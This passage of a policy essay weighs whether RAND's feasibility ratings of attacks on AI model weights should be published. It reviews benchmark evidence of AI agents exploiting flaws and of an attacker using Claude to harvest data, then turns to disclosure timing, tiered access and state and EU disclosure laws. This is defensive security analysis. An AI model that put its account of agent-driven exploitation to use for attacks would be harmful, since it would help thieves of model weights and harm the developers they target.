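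A description therefore nearly doubled the success rate, although the agents still failed most of the time. Over five attempts, one agent did better without the description because it could look for easier flaws than the one described. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three agents on 80 real flaws and found that they depended heavily on the guidance they received and did poorly when information was incomplete. Agents like these could have done little with a hint as vague as a feasibility rating.

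Agents improved a lot in 2026. *ExploitGym* (2026) gave agents known flaws to exploit, with security protections switched off and a limit of two hours per task. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and GPT-5.5 120 times. Some agents found and used a different flaw from the one they were given. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that by October 2025 agents could find and confirm real flaws without human help. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, could do the same about 10 months after the first system did.

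These results could mean that descriptions are becoming less valuable to attackers. *CVE-Bench* found that descriptions improved the best results by 12 percentage points. A description doesn't help an agent that can't exploit any flaws and adds little for one that finds plenty on its own, so the gain should rise as agents improve and later fall. The gain may already be falling for the strongest agents on ordinary software, but confirming that would require running them with and without descriptions of the same flaws.

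The same agents would probably have gained much less than the 12 points from RAND's table. Each description in these tests concerned a specific flaw in a specific product, and a feasibility rating does not identify such flaws.

Agents also make it less useful to know which method to try first. Bostrom worried that a ranking would shorten an adversary's search, but an attacker whose agent can try many methods with little effort needs the ranking less. This applies only to attacks that a computer can carry out and repeat. An attacker can't safely try bribing fifty employees, because one of them is likely to report the offer. The ranking's rows about people and buildings therefore remain more useful to attackers.

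An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes a real attacker who gave Claude vague, low-skill prompts and let it work out the rest, from identifying possible weaknesses to harvesting data. This is bad for defenders because a lack of skill used to hold many amateurs back. But Claude also chose the method, so this attacker had little use for a feasibility table.

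AI agents may have a greater effect on what developers can safely reveal about themselves. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers have concentrated on widely used software because developing an attack has high fixed costs. As agents reduce those costs, software with few users becomes worth attacking too. That includes an AI developer's internal tools, so publishing details of them is riskier than it was.

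### Whether attacks follow disclosure sooner

In demonstrations, AI has quickly turned public security fixes into working attacks. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote web browser exploits from public patches within hours. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. That amount is the whole budget of an amateur in RAND's lowest class of attackers.

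Records of real attacks are less clear. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) examined 495 flaws added to the company's list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reported that the number of new high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) gives Rapid7's figures for how quickly flaws were exploited. Lbath and colleagues made their own measurements and also cite those of Mandiant, another security company.

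| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from publication to listing by CISA, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend |
| VulnCheck | Share of exploited flaws already under attack by the day of publication | Down from 29% in 2025 to 23% in early 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to known exploitation | Down from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026 |
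| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to listing by CISA | Down from 8.5 days to 5 days in 2025 |
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 days in 2023, about −7 days in 2025 |

Most of the fall in Mandiant's figures, which look the most alarming, came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. The negative figure means the average first attack came before the patch, so many attackers can't have learned of the flaw from the patch.

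VulnCheck's median got shorter because of flaws that had been public for more than 31 days. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, much the same as in earlier years, so the shorter median doesn't show that attackers are attacking new flaws faster, either. Rapid7 may disagree with Lbath and colleagues partly because they left out flaws that CISA took more than 90 days to list.

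Attackers had not clearly sped up by the middle of 2026, even though far more flaws were becoming public. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records of flaws from January to October, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. They suggest two explanations but can't distinguish between them using the records. Defenders may have handled the extra flaws without slowing down, or attackers may not yet have been using AI at scale or in ways that show up in the records.

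The figures for 2026 also stop too early to settle the matter. VulnCheck's end in June, and the CISA comparison covers flaws published up to mid-July. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found that agents worked faster than human attackers without such tools, searched exhaustively and were cheap to run at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It also found that they exploited no new weaknesses, that their activity was easy to detect, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly all of it.

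Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws vendors were finding. Both accounts can be true if attackers were using agents mainly on old weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, rather than on newly published flaws. That would also explain why measures of the time from disclosure to attack barely changed.

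The NCSC's account suggests that RAND's table has little to do with the recent rise. Attackers are using agents on weaknesses that were already well known, so a ranking of familiar methods would not have helped them much. A table that gives these weaknesses high ratings can still help defenders choose the right things to fix, but so can most basic security advice.

### Whether a model could write the table

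Withholding RAND's table achieves nothing if an attacker can get an equally good one from a model. The closest tests, which used related tasks, suggest that models can produce a draft but not a reliable one.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared cybersecurity risk ratings from five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with those of human experts. The models' ratings averaged 1.66 points lower. On RAND's scale, an error of that size would turn a 3 into roughly a 1, enough to move the measures against that attack to a higher security level.

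The same error would matter less to an attacker. A model that underrates every attack by a similar amount still ranks them correctly, and an attacker needs the ranking to choose a method. A defender needs to know whether an attack is feasible. Model-written tables with this bias would therefore replace published ratings better for attackers than for defenders, provided the models get the ranking right.

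Other tests found problems beyond the level of the ratings. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well 52 configurations of eight models could sort threats to 5G phone networks using STRIDE, a standard scheme for threat modelling. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) found that models could greatly reduce threat analysts' work but had trouble identifying attackers' techniques and matching them to MITRE's ATT&CK database. The five models in the comparison of risk ratings date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

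A model asked for a feasibility table could also use RAND's 2024 table and the descriptions in its 2026 report to fill in the 220 missing scores in minutes. It would probably come close on conventional computer intrusion, where public evidence is plentiful and RAND's experts mostly agreed in 2024.

An AI agent would have much less public information about the most capable states, because some of what the experts knew came from cases that never became public. Withholding ratings is therefore more effective for states than for amateurs and criminals. But the leading states need the ratings least, so secrecy might still hinder mainly the less capable intelligence agencies.

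AI agents also weaken the case for publishing by making ratings easy to draft. A security team can ask a model for a table about its own company and give it private facts about the company's defences that an outsider doesn't have. RAND's table would still be better for settling arguments, because an auditor and a developer can both cite the same published rating, while neither has much reason to trust a draft from the other's model.

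### How the attacker classes age

RAND defines each attacker class by people, time and money. All three buy more than they did in 2024 if an agent can do part of the work. OC2, the lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000, is a useful case to work through. The assumptions are:

- "Several weeks" means six weeks, and the "several months" available to OC3's ten professionals means 26 weeks. OC2 then has 6 weeks of labour, and OC3 has 260.
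- An exploit that costs an agent $1,000, as in Epoch AI's figures, would take a professional four weeks. Agent labour therefore costs $250 for a week's worth of professional work.
- The attacker spends the full $10,000 on agents, whose work is as good as a professional's.

The money buys 40 weeks of labour, for a total of 46. That is nearly eight times what OC2 had before and about 18 percent of what OC3 has. The classes grow by multiples, so on a logarithmic scale the lone professional is about halfway to OC3. The price would have to fall to about $39 a week for the attacker to match OC3's labour. The four-week figure is a guess. If a professional needed only one week, the attacker would have 16 weeks of labour, not 46.

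More labour doesn't raise every rating equally. The table below shows, for five of RAND's vectors, whether cheap labour could close the gap between the two classes.

| Attack vector | OC2 | OC3 | Could agent labour close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software | 4 | 4 | There is no gap |
| Social engineering | 4 | 5 | Probably |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 4 | Probably |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 2 | Possibly |
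| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 4 | No, since it takes money and contact with staff |

Agents do least to close the largest gap. In the rows where labour matters most, the lone professional's ratings were already fairly high in 2024, so they had less room to rise. The exception is zero-days, where a move from 1 to 2 would make the vector feasible for a new class of attacker and bring the matching defences down to SL2.

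A reader can correct for this either by treating a lone professional with agents as stronger than OC2 and keeping the old ratings, or by keeping that person in OC2, whose definition hasn't changed, and raising the ratings. Doing both would count the same improvement twice.

Nevo and colleagues warned that new tools and infrastructure would make existing attacks more accessible. RAND also marked the AI-specific rows with asterisks as liable to change fast, and attackers have since become active in them. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. But RAND put no asterisk on exposed credentials, faulty configuration, unpatched software or the discovery of individual zero-days, and agents have made attacks cheaper in all of these areas. Revising only the marked rows would therefore miss much of what has happened.

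The pace has not slowed since the NCSC's November account. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), from the trade site KBY Technologies, reports that the agency did so because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a test that contained no planted flaw. Weaker attackers may soon have similar tools. GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12 percent of attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview.

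Better defences could push ratings the other way, because RAND's average company has whatever security anyone can readily obtain, which now includes AI tools. VulnCheck expects wider access to advanced models to help defenders more than attackers. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects the reverse in the short term because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Lbath and colleagues found that the result depends on who owns the code. Three vendors that scanned their own software shipped many times more fixes than before, but outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 percent of bulk reports. An AI developer can fix its own code quickly but must wait for others to fix much of the software it runs.

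Ratings that are now too low will mislead defenders more than attackers until someone revises them. An amateur who believes an outdated rating of 1 may not attack, which is a small benefit. But an attacker with a cheap agent can test the rating by attempting the theft, while a company that trusted it may find out it was wrong only after a break-in.

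## What lies between open and secret, and who decides?

RAND had options between publishing all 190 ratings and publishing none. It could have published less detail or given the full table to fewer people. Both options keep some information from attackers but also disadvantage defenders in some way.

### Publishing less detail

The simplest change is to make the scores coarser. RAND could have used three bands, calling a 1 low, a 2 or 3 medium, and a 4 or 5 high. Or it could have marked only whether each attack vector is feasible for each attacker class, which is all its starting rule for the security levels requires.

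The method used earlier to value Bostrom's search task also roughly estimates how much this would hinder attackers. This time, the attacker picks at random from the best group identifiable from the published scores. The percentages are again the chances of progress against an average technology company.

| What RAND publishes | Lone professional (OC2) | Criminals or insiders (OC3) |
|---|---|---|
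| No ratings | 22% | 43% |
| Feasible or not | 39% | 53% |
| Three bands | 70% | 73% |
| All five points | 70% | 90% |

A yes-or-no table gives criminals about 10 of the 47 percentage points they would gain from the full table. A table with three bands protects much less. It doesn't hinder the lone professional at all, because only two attack vectors fall in the high band for that class of attacker.

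Regulators and auditors lose little with the yes-or-no version, since they can still see which attacks a company must be able to stop. Security teams lose more, because a company that wants to stop criminals would see that 29 vectors are feasible but not that 13 of them are much more likely to work than the rest.

RAND could also publish the security levels without any table. It came close to this in its 2026 report, which included five levels and 44 attack vectors but not the scores. Many readers need only a level. For instance, METR's sample *Safety Security Framework* sets RAND's SL3 as the minimum level of protection. But readers who see only the levels can't tell when a protective measure needs to change.

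Leaving out the two state columns would remove 76 ratings, including those most likely to help a moderately capable intelligence agency. It would also leave nine rows containing only 1s. A company might think those attacks are harmless, while an attentive agency would guess that RAND had listed them because states can carry them out. To avoid this, RAND would also have to delete those nine rows, which are the most likely to tell a company something new.

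### Publishing to fewer people

Delay works best for information that becomes less dangerous with time, such as RAND's list of eight urgent priorities. It suits the ratings poorly because they go out of date. With a two-year delay, the 2024 table would have been published in 2026, when AI agents had probably made some of its ratings too low.

A restricted annex is a separate document for approved readers. RAND could have put the range of expert opinion behind each rating in one, along with the cases experts described in confidence. Other readers would have to take the public report's numbers on trust, and somebody would have to choose the approved readers.

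Companies can also share information among themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers flaws that let people bypass a model's safeguards, attempts at unauthorised access, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members could share a full feasibility table in the same way. But small developers and suppliers outside the forum would not receive it, and the public sees too little of what the members exchange to judge whether it improves their security.

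Tiered access gives everyone a general version and gives vetted readers the details. The best recent model comes from biology, where companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested that software with altered versions of toxins and other harmful proteins that AI tools had designed. Thousands of the variants passed undetected. A team from several organisations updated the software before the paper appeared in *Science*, and *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes how they worked together. The updated software still missed about 3 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work, so the details remained dangerous.

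The paper describes the weakness and the fix in general terms. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by how hazardous they are. Researchers apply to IBBIS for access, and it checks who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can release material that is no longer dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

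AI developers restrict some models in a similar way. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic run trusted-user programmes for GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science.

IBBIS guards files that someone could use directly to get a dangerous order past screening. A feasibility table contains nothing that useful, so years of vetting are harder to justify. The table is also much easier to leak, since its 190 digits fit in a text message. Tiered access would make more sense for the evidence behind the ratings than for the ratings.

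### Who decides now

The authors usually decide first how much to publish. RAND had reason to publish its 2024 report because it commits itself to "open publication" of its findings. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the report, so no client could ask for secrecy. Nevo and colleagues thank two peer reviewers, one at RAND and one at another research institute. Such reviewers can object to a risky passage, but their main job is to judge whether the work is sound.

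Developers decide what to reveal about their own defences, subject to a few laws. They also have a say in what outside evaluators reveal, as when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence. Governments can classify what their own agencies know. But US classification covers only information the government owns, produces or controls, so it would not normally cover a table a private institute compiled from interviews.

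All of these parties have interests. A research institute gains attention by publishing, a developer avoids embarrassment by keeping quiet, and an intelligence agency may want to keep using a method that a fuller warning would help foreigners to block. IBBIS is useful partly because it doesn't sell DNA, though it isn't fully independent of the paper, since its co-author Tessa Alexanian works there. AI security has several possible counterparts to IBBIS, but the Frontier Model Forum belongs to companies whose defences are in question, and the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones.

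### What developers have to publish

No law discussed here requires anyone to publish feasibility ratings. The laws cover what developers reveal about their own security, and they differ mainly in who sees the information withheld from the public.

California's transparency act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Its main duties, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish how they protect unreleased weights, but the law doesn't specify which attackers the protection should stop.

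The developer makes its own redactions. It must describe and justify them and keep the original text for five years, but SB 53 does not require it to send that text to the state. Large developers do send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

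SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign state stole a developer's weights, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft until someone was hurt as a result. This limits what California can learn about how often such attacks succeed, which anyone checking a feasibility rating would need to know.

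New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, they can make redactions, for example to protect trade secrets. The act differs from California's in giving New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department may therefore be able to specify what developers can redact.

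Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

The European Union goes further in naming attackers and in giving a regulator the full text. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The duties behind it are binding and were in force by September 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). The passage quoted in METR's comparison asks only for "adequate" cybersecurity, but elsewhere the code requires developers that sign to set a "Security Goal". The goal must state which attackers their protections are meant to stop, including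 insiders and "non-state external threats".

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines those outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major infrastructure but no access to the target. Apart from the currency, this is almost identical to the part of RAND's OC3 that covers outsiders. The code doesn't name states among the attackers developers must protect against, but the goal must cover any other attackers the developer expects.

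The code also lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the list. The measures include encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy, and limiting how much data can leave the systems that use them. A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same ends, and need not protect a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

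Developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report covers the security goal, all the protective measures, and how they meet the goal. It should also cover how far the measures follow relevant guidance, and the code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and developers can remove from it anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

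This is close to publishing levels without the table. The public can read a description of the attacker and a list of measures, while the regulator sees what each company has done. The code cites no feasibility rating, but an AI Office official could use RAND's OC3 column to check whether a company had overlooked an attack. The code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident, which a developer must report within five days even if nobody is hurt. Over time, the AI Office could learn more about successful thefts than RAND's experts knew in 2024.

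### The American security playbook

Bills in both houses of Congress proposed that the NSA write an "AI security playbook". FedScoop reported that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced the Senate version. AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* shows that the playbook would have two parts. One would contain detailed methods and intelligence assessments, which the NSA could put in a classified annex. The other would contain unclassified general guidelines and best practices suitable for private companies.

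Congress passed a different version in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) replaces the playbook with "security guidance" on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The NSA must identify weaknesses and defences, then share the guidance with whichever agencies, researchers and companies its director thinks appropriate, "at unclassified or classified levels". The section sets no deadline. It also drops the requirement for an unclassified part, so the NSA could comply with a document that only people with security clearances may read.

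The NSA could improve RAND's ratings most in the OC4 and OC5 columns, where RAND's experts disagreed most, because it knows far more about what states can do. But it also benefits from what other people don't know. *Side Channels*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives an example. In the 1960s, NATO began work on standards to stop electronic equipment from leaking secrets through stray signals. America and Britain gave their European allies selective advice so that they could keep spying on those allies. The Soviet Union became skilled at the same technique and spied on all of these countries.

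More of this evidence may become secret. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the White House is also planning a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. Only people with clearance could use its results to help update RAND's ratings for attackers who use AI.

### Objections to restriction

Critics of secrecy argue that it lets companies hide weak security. Giving a regulator an unredacted copy partly answers this concern, if the regulator has enough skilled staff to read it. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's security chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. California relies more on deterrence. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their published frameworks, and the five-year rule preserves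 evidence for later investigations.

This objection applies less to RAND's table, which rates an average company and so does not expose any particular one. Restricting the table would deprive customers, journalists and legislators of a standard they can use to question a company's claims.

Restricting access also makes mistakes harder to find. Vetted readers can correct some of them, as the smartcard community can, but people in the same field may share blind spots. A yes-or-no table would at least leave mistakes about the line between 1 and 2 where the public could see them. The European allies in Anderson's example had no public version to compare with the advice they received.

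Finally, restricted files leak. Nevo and colleagues list several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, citing an article about the NSA among their sources. Suppose ten companies hold a restricted table, each with an independent 3 percent chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak is about 26 percent in the first year (1 − 0.97^10) and about 46 percent over two years.

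The usual reply to worries about leaks is that a leak only gives attackers what publication would have given them at once. Keeping the ratings secret for two years may also be enough, since they go out of date about as fast. But a state that steals the table quietly gains the information while small developers outside the group still don't have it. States are the attackers most able to do this, so restriction is least reliable for the rows that seem to need it most. Companies should therefore not rely on the secrecy of the ratings for their protection, as Kerckhoffs would have advised.

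### Three rows, three decisions

Suppose RAND is preparing a new edition of its table in late 2026 and has to decide how to release three of the rows. Nevo and colleagues gave those rows the following ratings in 2024.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

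RAND should publish all five ratings for attacks on unpatched software. Every class of attacker already knows the method, and CISA's public catalogue is a better guide than the ratings to which flaws to use. Nearly every company needs the warning, including many that no vetting scheme would reach, and the fixes already exist. The experts largely agreed about these attacks, so little is lost by giving a single number. But a list of the unpatched systems at a particular developer should stay with that developer and its auditors.

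The row on machine-learning software is less clear. A 4 for OC3 might lead a criminal gang to try a route it had not considered, which is an argument for a yes-or-no score. But VulnCheck's figures show that attackers have already found this route. A coarser score in the new edition would also hide little, because the 2024 ratings are still public.

Defenders have more to gain from the full ratings. Many companies run the same software, so RAND could not identify everyone who needs the warning. The rating of 1 for amateurs is also doubtful now that AI agents can find and exploit flaws cheaply, and raising it to a 2 would move the matching defences down to SL1. Outside researchers are well placed to notice such a change. RAND should therefore publish all five ratings with a date and the range of expert opinion, and revise them often. Anyone who finds a specific flaw should send the details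 to the software's maintainers and publish them after a deadline, as Project Zero does.

Information about side channels should be more restricted. Only states can make much use of it, and agencies of middling skill have the most to learn from it. The defenders are also few, mainly the leading AI developers and the companies that make their chips and build their data centres. Defending against side channels can involve changing equipment and buildings, which takes far longer than updating software.

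RAND can safely publish that side-channel attacks are feasible for states but not for other attackers. Anderson notes that Willis Ware's RAND reports of 1967 and 1970 mentioned that computers might leak data this way, and the protective measures for SL4 and SL5 also reveal this today. RAND should also say that the experts disagreed, because a company deciding whether to pay for shielding needs to know how uncertain the threat is.

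The exact ratings would add little for an attacker, but they would make the experts seem more certain than they were. The range of opinion and the cases behind it are more sensitive because they could show a moderately capable agency what has worked for others. RAND should put all of this in an annex for the few companies that can act on it. Those companies need to be able to challenge the rating of 2 for OC4, because the basic protection at SL4 depends on it. An intelligence agency could contribute evidence to the annex, but should not alone decide who reads it or what it leaves out.

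| Attack vector | For everyone | For selected readers | Who controls the restricted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software | All five ratings | Nothing | Nobody |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | All five ratings, with a date and the range of opinion | Details of unfixed flaws, for the software's maintainers | Whoever finds the flaw, until the deadline |
| Side channels | Feasible only for states, with a note that experts disagree | Exact ratings, range of opinion and cases, for leading developers and their hardware suppliers | RAND, with an outside committee |

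The treatment of side channels would not suit every attack that only states can carry out. Candidate placement, for example, is a risk for any company that hires, so restricting the exact figures to a small group of vetted readers would leave out most of those who need the warning. But even if RAND treated all nine state-only rows like side channels, it would withhold the exact figures for only 18 of its 190 ratings.
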